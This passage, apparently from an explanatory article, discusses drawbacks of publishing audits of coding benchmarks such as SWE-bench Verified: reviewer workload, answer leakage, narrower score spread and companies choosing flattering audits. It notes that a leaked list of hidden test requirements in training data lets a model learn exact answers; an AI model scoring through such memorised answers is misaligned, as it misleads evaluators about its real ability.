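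Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark but did not describe the tasks or explain how they had been checked. A company could keep such tasks secret and still publish some of the record of how it checked them, such as how many different correct solutions its staff had tried on each test.

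The most obvious drawback is the reviewing work. Even if language-model judges flag tasks to check, people still have to confirm the flags, and a benchmark's maintainers would have to repeat part of the review whenever they changed the tests.

Publishing the tests' hidden requirements also reveals answers. If a list that includes `edit_only` for django-14725 ends up in a model's training data, the model can learn the exact name to use. This matters little for SWE-bench, whose tests are already public, but it would harm a private benchmark like FrontierCode.

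The second score leaves less room to tell the best agents apart. An average top-30 submission fails only about 46 of the 383 Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges didn't flag, compared with about 130 in the full benchmark. Companies could also choose whichever audit made their model look best, unless the benchmark's maintainers settled on one list of clean tasks before anyone calculated the new scores.
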